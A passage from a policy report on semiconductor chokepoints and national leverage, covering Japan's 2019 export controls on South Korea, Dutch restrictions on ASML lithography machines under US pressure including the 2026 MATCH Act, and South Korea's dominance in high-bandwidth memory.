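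There is little sign that chip output suffered. Korean chip exports dipped in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time, and Makioka and Zhang call the evidence inconclusive. Haggard and Kim found no significant change in the profitability of Korean chip firms between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. In October 2019, the Korean trade ministry said it knew of no actual damage to production.

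Makioka and Zhang also estimate that South Korea's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that factories postponed deliveries because they could not be sure of having the chemicals to run the machines. The weak memory market could also explain the fall, which did not last.

### Why South Korea replaced some materials and not others

Kim explains the different responses with a model in which a buyer can stockpile or switch suppliers. Stockpiling makes sense if the buyer fears a refusal, and switching makes sense if buying from Japan has become permanently more troublesome. The choice depends mostly on how much the buyer was already buying from Japan. A firm that gets nearly all its photoresist from Japan has few other suppliers, so it stockpiles. A firm that already gets more than half its hydrogen fluoride elsewhere can order more from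 those suppliers.

The import data fit this well. Photoresist imports from Japan rose by 92% in July 2019, fell steeply two months later, and were back to normal within a year. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than 80% in the first month and averaged 12% of their previous level through the end of 2020. But Kim tuned part of the model to these outcomes, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Better evidence comes from how Korean firms treated some Japanese materials that were never controlled. As the model predicted, they stockpiled or replaced these too, apparently because they expected Japan to extend the controls.

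Korean producers probably filled much of the gap left by Japanese hydrogen fluoride after July 2019. China's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose, but the value of imports from China fell by about 35%. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that August that Soulbrain, a Korean producer, was already building a high-purity plant when the dispute began. In January 2020 the Korean government announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chips.

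Photoresist was much harder to copy. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, the leading Japanese supplier, said a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop. A Citigroup analyst said of the Japanese firms' experience that "the accumulation is just too big for new players".

The Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for domestic production of 100 materials and parts, but the money did not close this gap. Korean firms seem to have produced more of what they already knew how to make. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied listed Korean firms and found that those able to make the controlled materials expanded their plants but did not spend more on research. It also found no evidence that the subsidies increased research spending.

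The results since then fit that reading. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024, but that the progress was in photoresists for older processes. South Korea now makes its own liquid hydrogen fluoride, but Japanese firms still dominate supply of the gas form, which the most advanced chips need. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) cites the dispute as a case where coercion led the target to decouple from its supplier. That description fits liquid hydrogen fluoride but not EUV photoresist.

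### What Japan lost and what it obtained

The clearest losers were small Japanese chemical companies. Morita Chemical Industries, which sent over 90% of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, got no export permits for six months, and its annual profit fell by 90%. Quarterly operating profit at its competitor Stella Chemifa fell by 88%, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. In *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, the American trade officials Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019) had thought that Korean chipmakers stood to lose far more than Japanese suppliers in the short run, but also warned that the Koreans would eventually buy less from Japan.

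Japanese companies kept some of the lost business through their Korean subsidiaries. Makioka and Zhang studied four Japanese chemical makers whose sales at home shrank every year from 2019 to 2021. Over those three years, sales at their Korean subsidiaries averaged about 56% more than before the dispute. The profits might still reach Japan, but the Japanese government had less control over the goods.

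South Korea also retaliated by removing Japan from its own list of trusted trading partners, complaining to the World Trade Organization and announcing that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. The United States valued that agreement highly, and South Korea suspended the decision in November 2019, just before the agreement would have lapsed.

The dispute ended in March 2023. South Korea announced that a Korean foundation, funded by donations, would compensate the forced labourers, as DW's *S. Korea announces fund to compensate forced labor victims* (2023) reported. This meant the Japanese companies did not have to pay. Ten days later, Japan restored bulk licences for the three materials and South Korea agreed to withdraw its trade complaint. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) attributes Japan's decision to improvements in South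 Korea's export controls. The industry minister insisted that Japan had only "revised" the controls, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

Japan therefore got much of what it wanted, but it is hard to credit the controls. South Korea's concession came 44 months after the controls began, from a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who had wanted better relations with Japan since taking office. The United States was also pressing both governments to settle. By then South Korea needed little Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and the controls were probably more useful to Japan as something to give up in a settlement than as a threat.

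Hydrogen fluoride was too easy to replace to meet the first condition for leverage. EUV photoresist would have met it, but Japan approved the first shipments within about six weeks. One likely reason for the quick approval is that officials could more easily justify a long review for hydrogen fluoride, because of its link to chemical weapons. Another is that stopping photoresist exports would have hurt electronics makers around the world, including Japan's. How South Korea would have coped without the photoresist is still unknown.

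### Toshiba Machine and *The Japan That Can Say No*

Japan had itself faced such pressure in the 1980s. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The company got its export licences by describing the machines falsely. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from communist countries. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although the submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

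CoCom had no power to punish anyone, but the United States could close its own market. After the affair became public in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned and Japan tightened its export law. In 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred the federal government from buying most of the parent company's products. The Senate had earlier voted for a much wider import ban, but American electronics companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against it. Toshiba's position as a supplier therefore gave it some protection, even though the Japanese government made no threat.

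A year later the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that Japan should be bolder. In *The Japan That Can Say No*, his book with Akio Morita, the chairman of Sony, he claimed that American nuclear missiles depended on Japanese chips for their accuracy. He wrote that Japan would upset the military balance if it sold those chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

Ishihara had some reason to think Japan's position was strong. Goodman and colleagues note that Japanese firms raised their share of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from under 30% in 1978 to nearly 75% in 1986. But Japan relied on American forces for its defence and on American customers for much of its trade, and no Japanese government tried to carry out the idea. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By 2014 Japan had lost its strong position in DRAM, and two Korean companies and one American company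 had more than 90% of the market.

### Japan's hold today

Japan has kept its position in materials and equipment much better than its position in memory. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu, hold 97% of the market for EUV photoresist, according to SemiMedia. Jang reported in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* that JSR bought Inpria, an American developer of EUV photoresist in which Samsung and SK Hynix had invested. In 2024 a fund backed by the Japanese government took over JSR.

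Japanese firms still lead in silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron makes roughly nine in ten of the machines that spread photoresist on the wafer and develop it after exposure. Chip factories usually connect these machines directly to the lithography machine, so even an ASML machine is of little use without one. A complete stop to Japanese exports of EUV photoresist would affect TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the same time, and none could quickly replace the lost supply.

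The Japanese government might find such a halt hard to enforce. Its licences apply to goods leaving Japan, and it has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule to cover what Japanese companies make abroad. This gap became clear in 2019, when Samsung bought from Belgium, and Japanese suppliers have since expanded in South Korea.

In 2023 Japan joined the United States and the Netherlands in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, and the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press it to go further. Those controls follow American policy towards China. Japan does not appear to have withheld photoresist, wafers or coating machines for its own purposes in 2025 or 2026, or to have openly threatened to, even when China limited supplies of rare earths.

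## Dutch lithography machines and American pressure, 2018 to 2026

In 2023 the United States wanted Japan's help in restricting chipmaking equipment, but it needed the Netherlands even more, because ASML makes most of the world's advanced lithography machines. American governments have pressed the Dutch since 2018 to limit what ASML sells to China, and the Dutch have usually ended up doing so. No other middle power controls anything as hard to replace, so if supply gives any middle power influence over the United States, it should give the Dutch some.

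### How lithography works

A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of a chip onto a wafer coated with photoresist, by shining light through a mask or reflecting light off it. The light hardens or softens the photoresist. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the material underneath, strips off the remaining photoresist and starts again with the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre).

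The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest feature = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the manufacturing process. International export rules set k at 0.35 so that officials can compare machines. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and are called immersion machines, because a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises NA to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an NA of 0.33. The formula gives:

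- DUV immersion: 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres
- EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 14 nanometres

A factory can get finer detail from a DUV machine by multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern between several masks and exposes the wafer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a larger share of chips fail and the rest cost more to make. According to Dylan, DUV immersion is useful for the 40-nanometre to 7-nanometre chip generations, and EUV for 5-nanometre and below. These names no longer match any measurement on the chip.

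### Why ASML has no rival in EUV

EUV light is hard to make and handle. A laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000°C until they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. The light source has more than 450,000 parts, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds it around a laser from another German company, Trumpf.

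ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funds for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss had their own project, which merged with Intel's in 1999. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, but tensions between the United States and Japan kept out its rivals Nikon and Canon. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. After that, Dylan says, no other lithography company had access to the American patents.

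A competitor today would have to repeat research that cost tens of billions of dollars, and would need people who know how to run the machines. ASML's customers have its engineers stationed at their factories, who learn some tasks, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, only by doing them. Canon has invested for years in an alternative called nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly for the most advanced chips.

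### From the EUV ban to the deal of January 2023

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reportedly ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The first Trump administration lobbied the Dutch government against the sale, and in 2019 the Netherlands stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. ASML has never shipped one there. It kept selling DUV machines to Chinese customers, who used them mostly to make older kinds of chip.

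On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American sales to China of AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rules covered eleven types of equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. The United States acted alone at first because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could. It also wanted to show its allies that it would bear some of the cost.

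American officials could not stop at restricting American equipment. CSIS estimates that China would have needed decades to replace it alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American companies would then have lost a large market for almost no gain, and their foreign competitors would have grown stronger. The United States therefore badly wanted Dutch cooperation. The Netherlands had leverage because it was free to sell to China, and it did not have to threaten to cut off American chipmakers from ASML's machines.

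Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said in November 2022 that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and by the end of the month the United States had a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments never published it, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. According to CSIS, the two allies agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and to stop their companies from selling China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy.

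The Dutch then needed a new control, because the international list they were using, the Wassenaar Arrangement's, did not cover DUV. It covers lithography machines that use light below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. A DUV immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the formula above gives it a feature size of 50 nanometres, so it meets neither criterion. Russia could veto any change to the list, and the Netherlands acted under its own licensing powers instead.

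### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export controls mainly cover goods that are in the United States or come from there. Two rules extend the controls to machines ASML assembles in the Netherlands.

The de minimis rule depends on how much American content a foreign product contains. It works like this:

1. The exporter finds the American parts, software and technology in the product that would themselves need an American licence for the same destination.
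2. It divides their value by the value of the whole product.
3. If the result is above a threshold, the whole product needs an American licence. For most destinations, including China, the threshold is normally 25%.

Suppose a machine sells for €60 million and contains €3 million of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 5% of the price, so ASML would normally need only a Dutch licence. If the United States sets the threshold at zero, a single controlled part is enough for the machine to need an American licence.

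The foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made, and the value of its American content does not matter:

1. Officials ask whether American technology or software directly produced the item, or whether the item came from a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology.
2. They check whether the item is going to a country, buyer or use that the rule names.
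3. If both answers are yes, the exporter needs an American licence, even if the item has never been in the United States.

ASML would find it very hard to escape either rule. Apart from the light source from San Diego, it gets the tools that check wafers for defects from a subsidiary in San Jose, and it has a large research site in Connecticut. Its machines run on chips designed with American software. Separately from export law, the US also has a hold on ASML through the Department of Energy licence under which it makes EUV machines.

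The two governments extended their controls on DUV immersion machines in turn. They drew the line by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern over the previous one. A lower figure is better. Dylan gives the sequence:

| Date | Government | What it newly controlled | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less (NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) | Dutch export licence |
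| October 2023 | United States | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres (such as NXT:1970i and 1980i), if for making advanced chips | De minimis threshold of zero |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same overlay range as the American rule | Dutch export licence |
| December 2024 | United States | ASML machines re-exported from third countries | Foreign direct product rule |

The American rule of October 2023 stopped applying to these machines once the Netherlands put them on its own control list. The Dutch thus regained formal authority over their exports by adopting the limits the United States had set. The American rule of December 2024 exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan because both had similar controls.

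### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both sides of these negotiations, coded their answers by theme, and drew the three conditions for leverage from them. The study came out in 2026 on the blog Features and Targets as a preview of a longer paper. It treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that Dylan chose the supplier with the best chance of having leverage so that a negative result would cast doubt on weaker suppliers too.

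The interviews suggested that the Netherlands would not have restricted DUV machines when it did without American pressure. One former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch had good reason to hold back, since in 2024 ASML sold 70% of its DUV immersion machines to China and spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

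Some evidence suggests that the Dutch did have leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, and Lam Research, an American equipment maker, suffered most. The restrictions addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping China make up for its lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, called them a "down payment" and said that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game".

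The Dutch also appeared to gain time. They did not impose their controls until five months after the deal, and in September 2023 they gave ASML licences to keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch in one way, because they could tell China that they had no choice.

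Dylan thinks these gains were smaller than they looked. The United States would have restricted its own companies only if it expected this to hurt Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, so the five-month wait did not prove that Dutch resistance had worked. The extra shipments seem to have come from a misunderstanding or a loose reading of what the Dutch had promised. American officials complained when they learned of them, and in January 2024 the Netherlands revoked licences for two of the three models. The number of machines ASML was selling had also surprised the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink.

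The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and several former officials said they should have moved faster or pushed harder. When Dylan asked why they had not, some mentioned a risk that ASML and others would redesign their products to avoid American parts. Most often they said that the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred persuasion to force. No former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation. One interviewee said that if the two countries exchanged threats, "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

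These interviews are the best direct evidence on whether control of a chokepoint changed American decisions, but they have clear limits. Dylan spent a few weeks on the research, so the sample was probably small. The interviewees described events at least two years old, and former Biden officials have an obvious reason to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies. The Dutch also never openly threatened to withhold EUV machines from American chipmakers, so the interviews show that American officials did not expect such a threat, but not how they would have reacted to one.

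The dispute was also about China. The United States made the demand, and the Netherlands decided how far to resist. To use ASML for AI safety, the Dutch would have to make their own demand and persuade American companies to change how they develop AI, which is much harder than delaying an ally's request.

EUV machines easily meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful, partly because American chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. The Dutch position is weakest on retaliation, because ASML cannot build its machines without American parts.

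### The MATCH Act

Members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and a Senate version followed on 13 April. It would turn the American practice of pressing allies into a legal duty with a deadline. Under the House text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

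1. Within 60 days, American officials list the equipment that China cannot yet make in quantity at a comparable standard, and the Chinese factories to cut off. The list must include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay.
2. They negotiate with the governments of countries that make such equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan.
3. After 150 days, they tell Congress whether these governments have adopted controls with the same practical effect. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is already taking concrete steps.
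4. If an ally has not complied, the United States must extend its own controls to that country's equipment. The bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero and also covers machines containing chips that were presumably made with American technology.

The United States could lift its controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would mostly be exempt.

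The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines at the listed Chinese factories, and it defines servicing to include repairs, training, software updates and remote advice. This may matter more than the limits on sales, because Chinese companies have bought many DUV machines and depend on ASML's engineers to keep them working well.

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that the existing approach was too slow. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published on the American law and policy site Just Security, says that Chinese companies stockpiled older DUV machines before the Dutch extended their controls in September 2024, then used multi-patterning to make more advanced chips with them. It compares the act to a 1951 American law that threatened to end aid to countries that let controlled technology reach the Soviet bloc.

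ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). He has an interest in saying so, but Korea's response to Japan's controls on hydrogen fluoride suggests that he may be partly right. Lithography machines are far harder to copy, though, so China would probably take much longer than Korea did.

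The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before advancing it on 22 April. U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. It replaced a policy of refusing licences with a "presumption of denial", which leaves some room for exceptions. It required licences for servicing but did not set a policy of refusing them. But it also required the Commerce Department to write directly to the heads of foreign equipment companies about their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

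Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it. The House passed its own version that month, but the Senate's version stalled. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee is responsible for the Senate's MATCH Act, so his support probably helped it.

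By 8 December the bill's prospects were less certain. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might not be ready for the defence bill, in which case Congress would return to it in 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for further limits on exports of chip technology to China. A controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China had intensified the debate, according to the same report.

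### Dutch and European opposition

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill, the same month the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. After the talks, he said export controls worked best when countries cooperated out of conviction, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Relations were already strained because the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had accused ASML of getting around existing restrictions and said one of its most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denied this.

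The opposition became much louder in late November. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Parliament and then the cabinet decided to write to Congress. Sjoerdsma also cut short a visit to the Gulf for talks in Washington, planned for 9 and 10 December.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarises a Politico report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own commercial reason to object, since the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

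A good deal of money is at stake, though less than the alarm in the Netherlands might suggest. ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26% and 36% of its revenue, according to NL Times. It expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Demand from AI has raised ASML's quarterly sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and its quarterly profit has more than doubled in a year to €5 billion. ASML would probably survive losing its Chinese business, but the Dutch government would have lost control over exports from the country's most valuable company.

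### Nexperia and the risk of Chinese retaliation

The Netherlands also has to consider what China might do. In April 2026 China issued rules that let it forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign laws that it believes unjustifiably extend another state's jurisdiction. If the MATCH Act passed, American law could forbid ASML from repairing a Chinese customer's machine while Chinese law could punish it for refusing. Just Security argues that this legal conflict would disappear if the Dutch adopted the same controls themselves, because ASML would then be obeying Dutch law. However, China could still retaliate against the Netherlands.

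The Dutch had already experienced this with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's major decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's production and know-how would move to China. A Dutch court suspended the Chinese chief executive soon afterwards. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Within weeks carmakers were warning of shortages and Honda had cut production. The American and Chinese presidents then met, and partly because of a deal between their countries, China began to allow some shipments again in November. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, only seven weeks after issuing it.

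A safety condition on ASML's machines could expose the Netherlands to pressure from the United States and China at once. China already has no access to EUV machines, so a condition on new ones would have little effect on its AI companies. A condition on DUV machines or their servicing would affect China directly, and the Nexperia dispute suggests that China could retaliate quickly by restricting exports of goods unrelated to AI.

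### Whether Dutch leverage has grown since 2023

The Dutch are resisting more openly than they did in 2023, when they negotiated in private and accepted most of what the United States wanted. They have also turned a bilateral dispute into a European one. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that if the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask the United States not to enforce it. The EU could probably withstand American retaliation better than the Netherlands could alone, so its support might help the Netherlands meet the third condition for leverage.

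ASML's position has improved too. It depends less on China than it did in 2024, and the AI boom has made its machines more valuable to American companies, which would lose more from an interruption in supply than in 2023.

The United States still shows little sign of fearing that it will lose those machines. No Dutch minister appears to have threatened to withhold them, and the talk of European countermeasures is vague. The committee softened the bill in April, months before most of the European protests. Gallego complained that the bill was too broad, a concern that CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* had also raised. Dutch lobbying may have encouraged such doubts, and a delay until 2027 would be a real success for it, though one achieved through persuasion rather than leverage.

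In one respect the Dutch position is probably weaker than in 2023. According to the former officials, the United States was restrained mainly by its own wish to treat allies well. The MATCH Act would greatly limit that restraint by requiring the American government to act against any ally that missed the deadline. The Netherlands' plan to ask for non-enforcement depends on the same goodwill, which Congress is now trying to overrule.

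## South Korea's memory chips

South Korea, like the Netherlands, makes something that American AI companies would need years to replace. Samsung and SK Hynix produce about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in late 2026 customers wanted far more of it than the two companies could make. Since 2025 South Korea has bargained almost continuously with Washington over tariffs, factories and defence, and with American AI companies over processors and data centres. If scarcity gives a supplier influence, the results of this bargaining should show it.

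### Why an AI processor needs fast memory

A large model's weights do not fit in the small amount of memory on the processor. They are stored in memory chips beside it, and the processor has to read them again each time it generates a token (a word or part of a word). When the memory is too slow, the processor's arithmetic circuits stand idle.

Memory speed depends on how many connections run to the processor and how fast each one works:

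bandwidth = connections × bits per second per connection ÷ 8

An ordinary server memory module has 64 data connections, each running at, say, 6.4 billion bits per second, so it delivers about 51 gigabytes per second (a byte is 8 bits). A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, has 2,048 connections. At the industry standard's 8 billion bits per second each, it delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second, or 40 times as much.

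If a processor has to read 200 gigabytes of a model's weights for each token, eight HBM4 stacks could deliver them about 80 times per second, but eight ordinary memory modules could do so only twice. The processor can serve many users with each reading, but with ordinary modules each user would still get only two tokens per second. Kim Joung-ho, a professor at the South Korean technical university KAIST, told a forum that the bottleneck in AI had moved from computing power to data transfer, according to DIGITIMES.

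### Stacking, testing and new factories

An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve layers of memory on top of a base chip that manages traffic to the processor. The factory etches thousands of tiny holes through each layer and fills them with copper so that signals run straight down the stack. It grinds the layers to less than a tenth of a millimetre, tests them, bonds the ones that pass and tests the finished stack. TSMC or another packaging company then mounts several stacks beside the processor.

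One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer survives with probability p, and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. Lowering p from 99% to 97% therefore reduces the share of twelve-layer stacks that work from 89% to 69%.

Customers then run their own tests, because a stack that fails after packaging can ruin an expensive processor. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce said that SK Hynix, the most experienced maker, had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4. 권 reported that customers took longer to approve it, full production slipped to the third quarter, and SK Hynix used some of the capacity for ordinary memory instead.

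Building new capacity takes years, even for a company that already has the technology. SK Hynix broke ground on a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026 and expects mass production there in the second half of 2029 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). HBM also uses more factory capacity than ordinary memory, needing about three times as many wafers for the same number of bits by Micron's estimate.

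SK Hynix also has a commercial reason to expand carefully, since past memory booms ended in gluts. It is building the shells of new factories early but will open the cleanrooms in phases and install equipment as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

### The shortage of 2026

Samsung has been catching up with SK Hynix in HBM, while Micron has lost a little ground. The table's second-quarter estimates come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The table also includes a UBS forecast that 권 cites and TrendForce's figures for all DRAM from 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

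| Market | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| HBM output in bits, 2027 (UBS forecast) | 39% | 41% | About 20%, including any smaller makers |
| All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |

SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, a very high margin for a manufacturer, and it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its managers told analysts in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that they described the company's DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, counting orders still under negotiation. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices, including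 HBM, to rise by 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter, a slower rise than before, partly because long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of all purchases.

SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with fourteen customers, mostly for five years and with deposits. They cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The Korean government would therefore find it awkward to attach a safety condition to memory chips now. Australia announced its uranium terms before customers signed, but South Korea would have to change the terms for companies that have already paid deposits, much as Canada changed the terms for its European customers.

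### What a Korean cut would remove

Nvidia designed its Rubin processor to carry eight HBM4 stacks, each with twelve layers of 3 gigabytes:

8 × 12 × 3 = 288 gigabytes per processor

A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 400,000 such processors, assuming 2.5 kilowatts for each one and its share of cooling and networking. They would need 3.2 million stacks.

If South Korea stopped all HBM exports and Micron divided its output among customers as before, Micron would supply about 576,000 of the 3.2 million stacks, enough for 72,000 processors. The other 328,000 processors would have no memory. This estimate treats Micron's 18% share of revenue as its share of stacks, which is only roughly right. With the 20% share that UBS's forecast leaves Micron for 2027, the number of working processors would rise only to 80,000.

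Buyers could reduce the effect of a shortage by using less memory in each processor. Some of SK Hynix's customers have already asked for stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, so that they can equip more processors from a limited supply. If Micron made eight-layer stacks from the same total number of layers, it could equip 108,000 processors, each with a third less memory. The American government could also give American labs first claim on Micron's output, which would leave less for everyone else.

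Micron could also convert some of its ordinary memory lines. If it kept its 18% share of the HBM market in the third quarter, HBM brought in only about $3.6 billion of its $39.75 billion in DRAM revenue, so it has plenty of other production to convert. But it would need more stacking equipment and its customers' approval, and it would have to make five to six times as much HBM to replace the Korean suppliers entirely. HBM therefore easily meets the first condition for leverage, that the input is hard to replace.

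The direct cost to South Korea would be lower than the size of its chip industry suggests. Bernstein estimates Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined HBM revenue at $16.3 billion in the third quarter, about an eighth of their $128 billion in DRAM revenue. The companies could also use some of their HBM capacity for ordinary memory, as SK Hynix did when its HBM4 was late. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that new HBM prices would narrow the profitability gap with ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). This implies that ordinary memory had been more profitable. ASML has no comparable second market for its EUV machines, so South Korea probably comes closer than the Netherlands to meeting the second condition, if nobody retaliates.

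### What South Korea obtained from Washington

South Korea's main agreement with the second Trump administration dates from 2025, before the shortage became so severe. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025) lists its terms. The United States set a 15% tariff on most Korean goods, and South Korea committed $350 billion of investment, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. South Korea also won American approval to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and American support for a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing.

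Memory does not seem to have been the main reason for these gains. The fact sheet lists semiconductors as one of several industries for Korean investment, but shipbuilding has its own fund and commitments. American shipyards badly need help, and Korean companies are among the world's best shipbuilders.

In July 2025, South Korea announced that the United States would treat it no worse than "any other country" on chip tariffs. By November that promise had been weakened. According to KEI's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*, the comparison now covered only future agreements with countries whose chip trade was at least as large as South Korea's, which probably meant Taiwan.

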